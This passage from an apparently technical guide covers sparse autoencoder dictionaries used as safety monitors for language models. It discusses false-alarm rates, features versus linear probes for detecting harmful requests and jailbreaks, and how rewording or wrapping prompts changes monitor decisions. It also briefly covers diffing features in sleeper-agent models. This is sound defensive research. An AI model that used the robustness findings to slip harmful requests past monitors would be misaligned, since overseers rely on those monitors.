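| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

Doubling the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% nearly halves the precision. Detecting only 80% of the harmful conversations would lower precision much less, from 8.3% to 7.4%.

A precision of 8% may be good enough if a flag triggers only a second, more expensive check. If that check has the same error rates as the monitor and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, both will flag 81 harmful and 10 harmless conversations.

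Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of text. A user would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

Most studies report the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't involve a threshold, so a monitor with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold its user picks.

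### Features against trained probes

A single feature scores an activation much as a linear probe does, but the probe's weights come from labelled examples of the concept, so the probe should do better on text that resembles those examples. Researchers hoped that features would do better when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the text differs from the labelled examples.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average value at the last token differed most between the two classes. As baselines, they trained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, on the raw activations.

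They then simulated how a careful user would choose a method. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without, and compared the two picks on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers among the options slightly lowered average test performance.

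SAE classifiers still gave no meaningful advantage on average in any of three tests under harder conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. In the label-flipping test, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

In eight tasks the researchers changed the test text, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the changed text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one at all, which a label such as "mentions of living rooms" wouldn't show.

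Reading only the last token may have put the features at a disadvantage. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a small advantage for SAE features in detecting biology-related misuse, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE features won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. (They describe a sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, so these win rates are rough.)

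### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task much closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B instruct. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used prompts from other sources, along with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

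A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar text and 0.999 on the new text. No single Gemma Scope feature could fit even the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new text. The researchers had expected them to do better than the probe there, because a classifier with few inputs has less chance to learn accidental patterns.

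The dictionary probably caused some of the gap. Smith and colleagues found that a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activation when tested on familiar text, but 0.048 lower on new text. Testing only on familiar text can therefore make a reconstruction seem to preserve a concept better than it does.

The researchers suspected that the dictionaries did worse than the linear probe because Gemma Scope's training text lacked real chats. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap, and training new dictionaries entirely on chats did about as well. But the loss from using the reconstruction on new text fell only from 0.048 to 0.039, so the training text doesn't fully explain the problem.

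One of their results is useful for any monitor of user requests. Reading only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well as taking the highest value over the whole prompt, apparently because the model had gathered the relevant information there.

### Answerable questions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports more mixed results. Heindrich and colleagues looked for features that detect whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. They searched Gemma Scope's 131k-wide dictionaries for instruct models at layers 20 and 31, using 2,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset.

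At layer 31, the best features were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. The researchers then tested both on four other kinds of question without retraining. Several features and the probe did well on equations with or without an unknown variable. A few features matched the probe on another set of passages. Some features also did well on questions about celebrities and invented people, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions.

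Layer 20 had good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD hadn't picked them. Combining more features improved the results on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

A good feature is only useful if the user has a way to find it. If someone tests the top ten features on celebrity questions and keeps the best, they have used those questions to choose the feature, so a fair test needs a third kind of question. The probe's failure on celebrity questions shows that a high score on one dataset isn't enough to trust a probe either.

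### Where features can help

Researchers disagreed publicly about what the DeepMind results show. Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, classifiers built on a few of its features might not generalize to new text much better than an ordinary probe. Marks thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, and that the case for this idea was already fairly weak. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause. Someone choosing a monitor today has good reason to side with Nanda.

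The better argument for features is that people can read them. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They cleaned up this and other differences before the final tests. That probably helped the linear probe too, since it could have learned the same shortcuts. A dictionary trained on a different model from the one the user will monitor can also reveal such faults, because they are in the data.

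Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. Another feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. In a sample of CoLA sentences, a majority vote of three language models marked 25% as mislabelled. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression.

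But the researchers also found both problems with logistic regression, once they looked at the texts it scored highest. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern in the project, where early gains for SAEs disappeared when the team found a stronger baseline. Features still have a practical advantage, because sites like Neuronpedia have already collected examples and descriptions of them.

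Marks thinks features are most promising when no labelled data can isolate the concept. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies, and every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor a man. Training a probe on these labels won't make it ignore gender, but a person can read the feature descriptions and remove the features about gender. Even here, simply deleting gendered words from the text worked well, and Marks accepts that this weakens the example.

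### A toxicity classifier in 13 languages

The most encouraging result from 2026 is the toxic-text classifier in *Qwen-Scope*. The Qwen Team took 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic. In each language, they used 4,000 texts to find features that fire on many more toxic texts than clean ones, and tested the classifier on the other 1,000. The classifier has no trained weights of its own and flags a text if any of up to ten chosen features fires on any token.

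In English, the F1 score was above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Features found in English also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. Using a tenth of the labelled texts, about 400 per language, kept 99% of the performance. The scores are a little too high because they come from whichever layer did best on the test texts. A user could instead pick the layer whose best feature separated the labelled texts most clearly, which was usually the best layer or close to it.

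The Qwen Team did not compare the classifier with a trained probe, so the result shows that a few features can detect toxicity with only 400 labels, but not that they detect it better than a probe trained on the same labels.

The balanced test set also makes monitoring look easier than it is. If precision and recall are both 0.90, the classifier catches 450 of the 500 toxic texts and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If only 1 text in 1,000 were toxic, fewer than 1% of the texts it flagged would be toxic.

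If a monitor flags a text when any feature fires on any token, false alarms increase with the number of features and the length of the text. If each of ten features fires by mistake on 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, together they flag almost 10%. A single feature that fires by mistake on 1 token in 100,000 would flag about 1% of harmless conversations with 1,000 tokens, but almost 10% of those with 10,000. A threshold set on short prompts may therefore be far too low for long conversations.

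### Rewording and wrapping a prompt

Different wordings of the same request may activate different features. Mei and Ma measured this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), using 27 released dictionaries for eight models, including some from Llama Scope and both Gemma Scope suites. They altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and compared the active features before and after, at the last token of a phrase they had left unchanged. They calculated the overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

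They also trained classifiers on SAE features to detect harmful prompts, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, and counted how often the same alterations changed each classifier's decision.

| Alteration | Overlap of active features | Decisions changed, Gemma | Decisions changed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence added | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Competing task added | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
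| Instruction such as "restate and answer" added | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Request placed in a format, such as after "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Punctuation added | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Minor words replaced | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

If two versions have equally many active features, an overlap of 0.38 means they share about 55% of those features. Some of this change is appropriate, since an added sentence gives the model new information to represent. The overlap is also a poor predictor of how many decisions will change. In Llama, extra punctuation changed almost as many decisions as an unrelated sentence, although it changed far fewer of the active features.

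The AUC stayed above 0.90 throughout, so a user who tracked only the AUC would have missed the changed decisions. For example, if three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 4 and 5, and the threshold is 3.5, the detector classifies all five correctly. If a wrapper then adds 2 to every score, the ranking and the AUC are still perfect, but two of the three harmless prompts now raise an alarm. Something similar happened with Gemma, where the added context and wrappers, compared with the small edits, pushed both harmless and harmful prompts towards a "harmful" score.

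Mei and Ma set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless validation prompts, but even without alterations, the classifiers flagged 7.3% of the harmless test prompts for Gemma and 6.0% for Llama. That is 11 and 9 of the 150 prompts, where 5% would allow 7, so the excess could easily be chance. The classifiers also missed 23% of the harmful prompts for Gemma and 33% for Llama. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of either classifier's flags would be correct.

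Decisions close to the threshold were the least stable. Among prompts that a classifier had originally judged correctly, distance from the threshold alone predicted which would fail repeatedly after rewording, with an AUC of 0.86 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama. A user could send borderline cases for review. The two classifiers use 415 and 862 features, so changes in some features can offset changes in others. A monitor that reads a single feature lacks this protection and may be less stable.

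### Signs of unfamiliar text

A dictionary can also provide a warning that has nothing to do with any particular concept. When text is unlike what the model and the SAE were trained on, the SAE may reconstruct the activations badly, need more features, or both. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signs into an "energy score":

energy = ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ s + Σ f_i × log((1 − p_i) ÷ p_i)

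Here s is the median squared error on the training text, and p_i is how often feature i fires there. The second term gives rare features more weight. With natural logarithms, a feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, compared with 2.2 for one that fires on 1 in 10.

They first trained a small GPT-2 on simple children's stories without typos. When every word had a typo, almost 30% more features fired. The average energy score rose from 528 on clean text to 569 with typos in half the words. Dictionaries trained from three other seeds gave nearly identical results, so this use of an SAE doesn't depend on finding the same features again.

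The signal is weaker in a model trained on more data. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80% of the words raised the average score from 772 to 859, and the scores of clean and altered texts overlapped more than in the small model. The score may also fail to detect typos that are already frequent enough to reduce accuracy. Typos in only 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 66.7% to 51.0%, but in the small model, even texts with typos in 20% of the words had scores that overlapped heavily with those of clean text.

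An average over many texts is therefore more useful than a single score. If scores varied by 100 from text to text (an invented figure), a rise of 87 would be hard to see in one text. The average of 400 texts would vary by only about 5, so the same rise would be obvious.

Suresh and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks activate more features at the last token of the prompt than failed ones do. This comparison doesn't include ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a jailbreak detector based on the number of active features would raise.

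The researchers tested only dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. TopK dictionaries use the same number of features for every token, so only their reconstruction error can serve as a warning. The number can vary in JumpReLU dictionaries such as Gemma Scope's, but a user would have to test whether it rises on unfamiliar text.

A monitor can fail even when reconstruction error is normal. In tests on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A change in FVU is a good reason to recheck a monitor, but a steady FVU is weak evidence that its feature still tracks the concept.

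### Setting up a monitor

The user first collects text from the model that the monitor will watch, using its real chat template and conversations of realistic length. The user then divides the text into three parts, one for choosing the feature, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test. All versions of a conversation belong in the same part.

The user should choose the threshold based on how many false alarms reviewers have time to read. If they can read 50 flags a day and the model handles 10,000 conversations a day, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.5%. With 10,000 harmless conversations to calibrate on, the user sets the threshold just below the 50th highest score. If the monitor then misses too many harmful cases, the missed cases are worth reading, because absorption can make a feature miss every case that contains a particular word.

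The user should next test the feature on kinds of text that were not used to choose it or its threshold. If the data cover five subjects and four languages, the user can leave out one subject or language at a time, choose the feature and threshold again from the rest, and test on what was left out. The worst result is more informative than the average. The user should also reword and wrap some of the test prompts, as Mei and Ma did, and count how many decisions change when the threshold stays fixed.

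Once the monitor is running, the user can track the share of conversations it flags, along with FVU and L0. All three take little compute on a random sample and require no labels.

| What changes | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More flags, but FVU and L0 are steady | More harmful requests, or a new harmless topic that activates the feature | Read a sample of the flags |
| FVU or L0 rises, with no change to the model | A new language, format or subject | Label some of the new text and measure both kinds of error on it |
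| FVU or L0 changes after a model update | The activations have moved away from those the dictionary learned | Repeat the checkpoint tests and set a new threshold |
| Almost no flags | A changed template, a loading mistake or a feature that no longer fires | Run stored examples that the monitor used to catch |

The user should rerun the stored labelled examples after every model update, even if these figures look normal, because a single feature can drift without changing the averages much.

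Finally, the user should train a linear probe on the same labelled examples and compare it with the borrowed feature at the same false-alarm rate, on the same unfamiliar text. The evidence so far suggests that the probe will usually do better. If it does, the user can use the probe to flag conversations and the dictionary's features to look for what those conversations have in common, which may reveal that the probe has learned a shortcut.

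## Adapting the dictionary, training a new one or using a simpler method

When a dictionary fails a check, the user can replace it, adapt it or do without it. The amounts of text in this table come from published experiments and are only a rough guide.

| Option | Typical cost | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Another dictionary from the same suite | Minutes, once the user has saved the activations | The wrong width or L0, and sometimes a missing concept |
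| A probe or steering vector | Labelled examples of the concept | Almost any single concept the user can demonstrate |
| Fine-tuning the dictionary | 5 million tokens or more | A poor fit to a new checkpoint or new text |
| Low-rank adaptation of the model | 15 million tokens | Damage to the model's predictions from the reconstruction |
| A small extra dictionary | About 1 billion tokens per field | Missing content |
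| Moving a dictionary from another model | 200 million tokens, then 50–70% of a normal training run | No dictionary for this model |
| Training from scratch | Usually billions of tokens | Most faults, but the old labels no longer apply |

For a single concept, a probe or a difference-in-means vector takes little compute and has usually done better than a dictionary feature. Adapting the dictionary or training a new one takes more compute, and makes more sense for someone who needs many features or wants to find concepts that nobody has labelled.

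### Fine-tuning the dictionary

Fine-tuning continues the dictionary's training on activations from the user's own model and text. A few million tokens can be enough, as in the 2024 repair of the Mistral base dictionary. Gupte, Cai and colleagues divide the error of an old dictionary on a changed model into two parts:

error = error after ideal adaptation + staleness penalty

Fine-tuning can remove only the staleness penalty. Suppose FVU is 0.20 on the old model and 0.35 on the new one. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.22, staleness caused most of the increase. If FVU levels off at 0.33, the new activations are probably harder to describe with that many features, so a wider dictionary or a higher L0 may help more. In tests on Pythia-160M, the widest of three dictionaries went stale fastest.

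Fine-tuning a dictionary on narrow text can make it much worse on other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary on a billion tokens of UN debates. The variance it explained rose from 69% to 85% on debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general web text. That loss is acceptable for a monitor that will be used only on debates.

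### When a feature keeps its number but changes its meaning

Nothing in fine-tuning keeps a feature's meaning fixed. Feature 6510 keeps its number, so a lookup table will still return its old label even if that label no longer fits.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed individual feature numbers through the pretraining of Pythia-410M. The researchers trained a dictionary on one checkpoint, used it to initialize the next checkpoint's dictionary, and so on. Some features kept their meaning, but others switched from representing one word to another or grew into a broader concept. Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than pretraining does, so it would probably change the meaning of fewer features.

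The obvious test is to compare each feature's direction before and after fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They looked for features whose cosine similarity to their earlier direction fell below 0.7 both when they introduced the new model and when they introduced the new data. Of 256,000 features, 169 met both conditions. Claude linked 12% of these to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Most of the others had probably moved for unrelated reasons. Bricken and colleagues point out that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does.

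The same test can miss a real change. In the earlier "short" example, the "starts with S" feature has the decoder direction (1, 0) with or without absorption. Absorption changes its encoder direction from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and the cosine similarity between these two is 0.71. The encoder and decoder therefore both pass the threshold of 0.7, even though the feature no longer fires on "short".

A better test compares what the feature does:

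1. Run the old dictionary on the old model and the fine-tuned dictionary on the new model, using the same texts.
2. Correlate the feature's values in the two runs, and count how many of its 50 strongest examples are the same.
3. Score the old label on the fine-tuned feature, with near misses among the test texts.
4. Measure how well the concept can be detected from this feature alone, and then from the full code.

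If the correlation or the overlap is low, the feature needs a new label, written without looking at the old one. If the single feature has become worse at detecting the concept but the full code has not, the concept has spread over several features, as it did in Pythia-160M. It also helps to fine-tune a second copy of the dictionary on the original model and text for the same length of time. A feature that changes just as much in that copy changed mostly because of the extra training rather than the new model.

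### A small extra dictionary

Koriagin and colleagues avoid these changes by keeping the original dictionary unchanged and training a second one on its errors. The second encoder takes the ordinary activation h as input, but its decoder is trained to reproduce h − ĥ, the part the first dictionary missed. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. If h is (3, 4) and the first dictionary returns (3, 0), the second should output (0, 4).

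The extra dictionary had only 1,024 features, with about five active per token. It had no constant term, so it added nothing when none of its features fired. The table shows the variance explained before and after adding an extra dictionary. The Llama dictionary came from Llama Scope.

| Text | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 55% → 70% |
| Russian | 46% → 73% | 66% → 71% |
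| UN debates | 69% → 77% | 67% → 76% |

On general text, every score changed by less than 1%. The old features and their labels don't change, and a user can add several extra dictionaries at once. The Qwen dictionary with all three attached still explained 77% of the variance on the debates.

Training on the errors may matter less than freezing the old features. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original dictionary and trained only those, the expanded dictionary explained just as much variance on the debates, with 64 active features per token instead of 61. Neither method repairs an old feature that is too broad or that misses cases because of absorption. The new features also need labels, and better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that one of them represents the user's concept.

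### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the dictionary fixed and change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + AB

where A and B are thin matrices with few numbers to train. They insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model and train A and B so that its predictions match those of the original model.

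With Gemma Scope dictionaries and 15 million tokens, adaptation removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss. A dictionary that raised the loss by 0.20 before adaptation would raise it by 0.09 to 0.14 afterwards. Adapting only the layer after the dictionary gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers.

For these dictionaries, Chen, Engels and Tegmark changed only the layers after the SAE, so on any given text the SAE receives the same activations as before and every feature keeps its value. The adaptation therefore can't improve a monitor or add a missing concept. It mainly helps researchers who trace how features affect one another by running a model on reconstructions at several layers. With seven Llama Scope dictionaries inserted at once, adaptation lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

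The evidence that the method improves features is weak. In a test that adapted every layer, accuracy at classifying text with one feature rose from 0.732 to 0.760, a gain within the noise Chanin found for the original version of that benchmark. The researchers also acknowledge that their method changes the model under study, which some applications can't accept. A finding about the adapted model may not hold for the one people use.

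### Model stitching

Sometimes a dictionary exists for a small model but not for a larger one in the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transfer the dictionary to the larger model using two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

The first step is to choose a layer in A and find the layer in B whose activations are most closely related to it linearly. The second is to run both models on the same text and fit

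h_B ≈ P_up h_A + b_up

h_A ≈ P_down h_B + b_down

The training loss penalises errors in both directions, and also on round trips, such as from A to B and back to A.

The third step takes an activation from B down to A, applies A's dictionary, and takes the result back up. Because the maps are affine, all of this collapses into a single new dictionary for B:

W′_enc = W_enc P_down

b′_enc = W_enc b_down + b_enc

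W′_dec = P_up W_dec

b′_dec = P_up b_dec + b_up

For example, suppose the small model represents two quantities as (a, b) and the large one represents them as (2b, a, c), where c is a quantity the small model doesn't represent. The downward map turns (x, y, z) into (y, x ÷ 2). A feature with encoder and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) in the small model gets the encoder direction (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the decoder direction (1.6, 0.6, 0) in the large one. The feature detects the same combination of a and b as before, but no feature in the moved dictionary can detect or change c. The feature's decoder direction is also 1.7 times as long, so a steering strength chosen for the small model would be too high.

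The moved dictionaries are poor before further training:

| Models | FVU on the small model | FVU on the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The last step is therefore to continue training on B's activations. On Pythia-160M, dictionaries that started this way reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than dictionaries trained from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

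This saving is more useful to a borrower than to someone starting with nothing, who would have to train the small model's dictionary first. By the paper's estimates, a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for that dictionary and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the large model's. Halving the large model's run saves 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, fewer than it takes to train the small dictionary. The estimates leave out the compute needed to run the models and collect activations.

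To see which features transfer, Chen, Merullo and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version of a sentence and semantic if it fired on only some. They then measured how similarly each feature contributed to next-token predictions in the two models. In GPT-2, structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred fairly well. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly.

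Steering vectors transferred just as unevenly. A German vector moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B produced German in 83% of replies, compared with 85% for the larger model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Vectors for more common languages generally transferred better. Vectors for following instructions transferred less well, possibly because the maps' training data didn't include the markers in chat templates. A refusal feature that fires on those markers could transfer poorly for the same reason. The experiments covered only models from the same family.

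### Dictionaries that serve several models

A shared dictionary would let people label features once and reuse the labels for many models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains one for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share one list of features. During training, all four models process the same passages, and each model's code is used to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. The active features are selected jointly across the models half the time and from one randomly chosen model the other half, so that a user can later run a single model without the others.

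The shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries do. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.197, about 17% higher than the 0.169 for separate dictionaries.

To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything already trained and fit only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases. The new encoder learns to select the features that the original models select on the same text, and during training it again selects features alone half the time. Qwen3.5-2B running alone had an explained variance of 0.78 with this solo training and 0.35 without it. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct did slightly better with the shared dictionary than with its own, by a factor of 1.006.

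Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the old labels still apply. Stronger evidence is that the typical feature's values in the instruct model had a correlation of 0.79 with its values in the original models, and 31 of its 50 strongest examples were the same.

Good labels carry over fairly well between models, but only 17% of the sampled features had a label that was clear enough in at least one of the four original models. Those labels had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four, which is too high an estimate for the other models because it includes those where the label had already passed. The effects of features are less consistent. Scores for how strongly a feature promotes its expected words had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, so a user should repeat any steering test on the new model.

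*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) builds a shared dictionary for image models. A learned gate sends each feature mostly to either a decoder that all the models share or each model's private one. The dictionary explained 60% of the variance, compared with 71% for ordinary SAEs trained on one model.

Zhu and Luo attached a new model, CLIP, by training only a linear input layer and a private decoder. The shared and private decoders together explained 83% of the variance, and the shared decoder alone explained about half. The 83% may overstate the fit, because the new input layer can make the activations easier to reconstruct. Zhu and Luo judged the attachment by reconstruction, which doesn't show whether CLIP's features have the same meanings.

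Neither method is close to replacing the main public suites yet. Ognev and colleagues tested small models on English educational text, mostly at one depth, and attached only one instruct model.

### Training from scratch

Training a new dictionary lets the user choose the checkpoint, text, width and L0. The old labels will no longer apply, because many features will have no counterpart in the new dictionary, as Paulo and Belrose found, and the rest will have new numbers. Anyone training a new dictionary should plan to use at least two seeds and to label the features. Including some of the intended task's text in the training data probably helps more than a small improvement in the SAE's design.

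### Choosing a remedy

| Failed check | Try first | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The published scores don't match | Fix the site, scaling, tokens or activation function | Ask the publisher, or use another release |
| Error is high outside the dominant direction | Leave extreme tokens out, or use another dictionary | Train a new one with that direction removed |
| The dictionary fits the old checkpoint but not the new one | A dictionary for the exact checkpoint, or a short fine-tune | Train from scratch |
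| The concept is missing | A wider dictionary, or one trained on closer text | A probe for one concept; an extra dictionary for a whole field |
| One feature catches only part of the concept | A set of features, or another width or L0 | A probe |
| The feature doesn't reappear under another seed | Repeat the analysis with other dictionaries | Limit the finding to this dictionary |
| The label is wrong | Write a new one from the user's own text | Choose another feature |
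| The feature detects the concept but doesn't steer towards it | A feature with a higher output score, often in a later layer | A prompt or a difference-in-means vector |
| The reconstruction harms the model's predictions | Keep the error term | Low-rank adaptation, if changing the model is acceptable |
| No dictionary exists for this model | A probe or steering vector | Stitch one from a sibling model and continue training |
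| The monitor raises too many false alarms or misses too much | A linear probe on the same examples | Add a second check, or collect more varied examples |
| A fine-tuned feature has changed its meaning | Write a new label and set a new threshold or strength | Return to the original dictionary and add an extra one |
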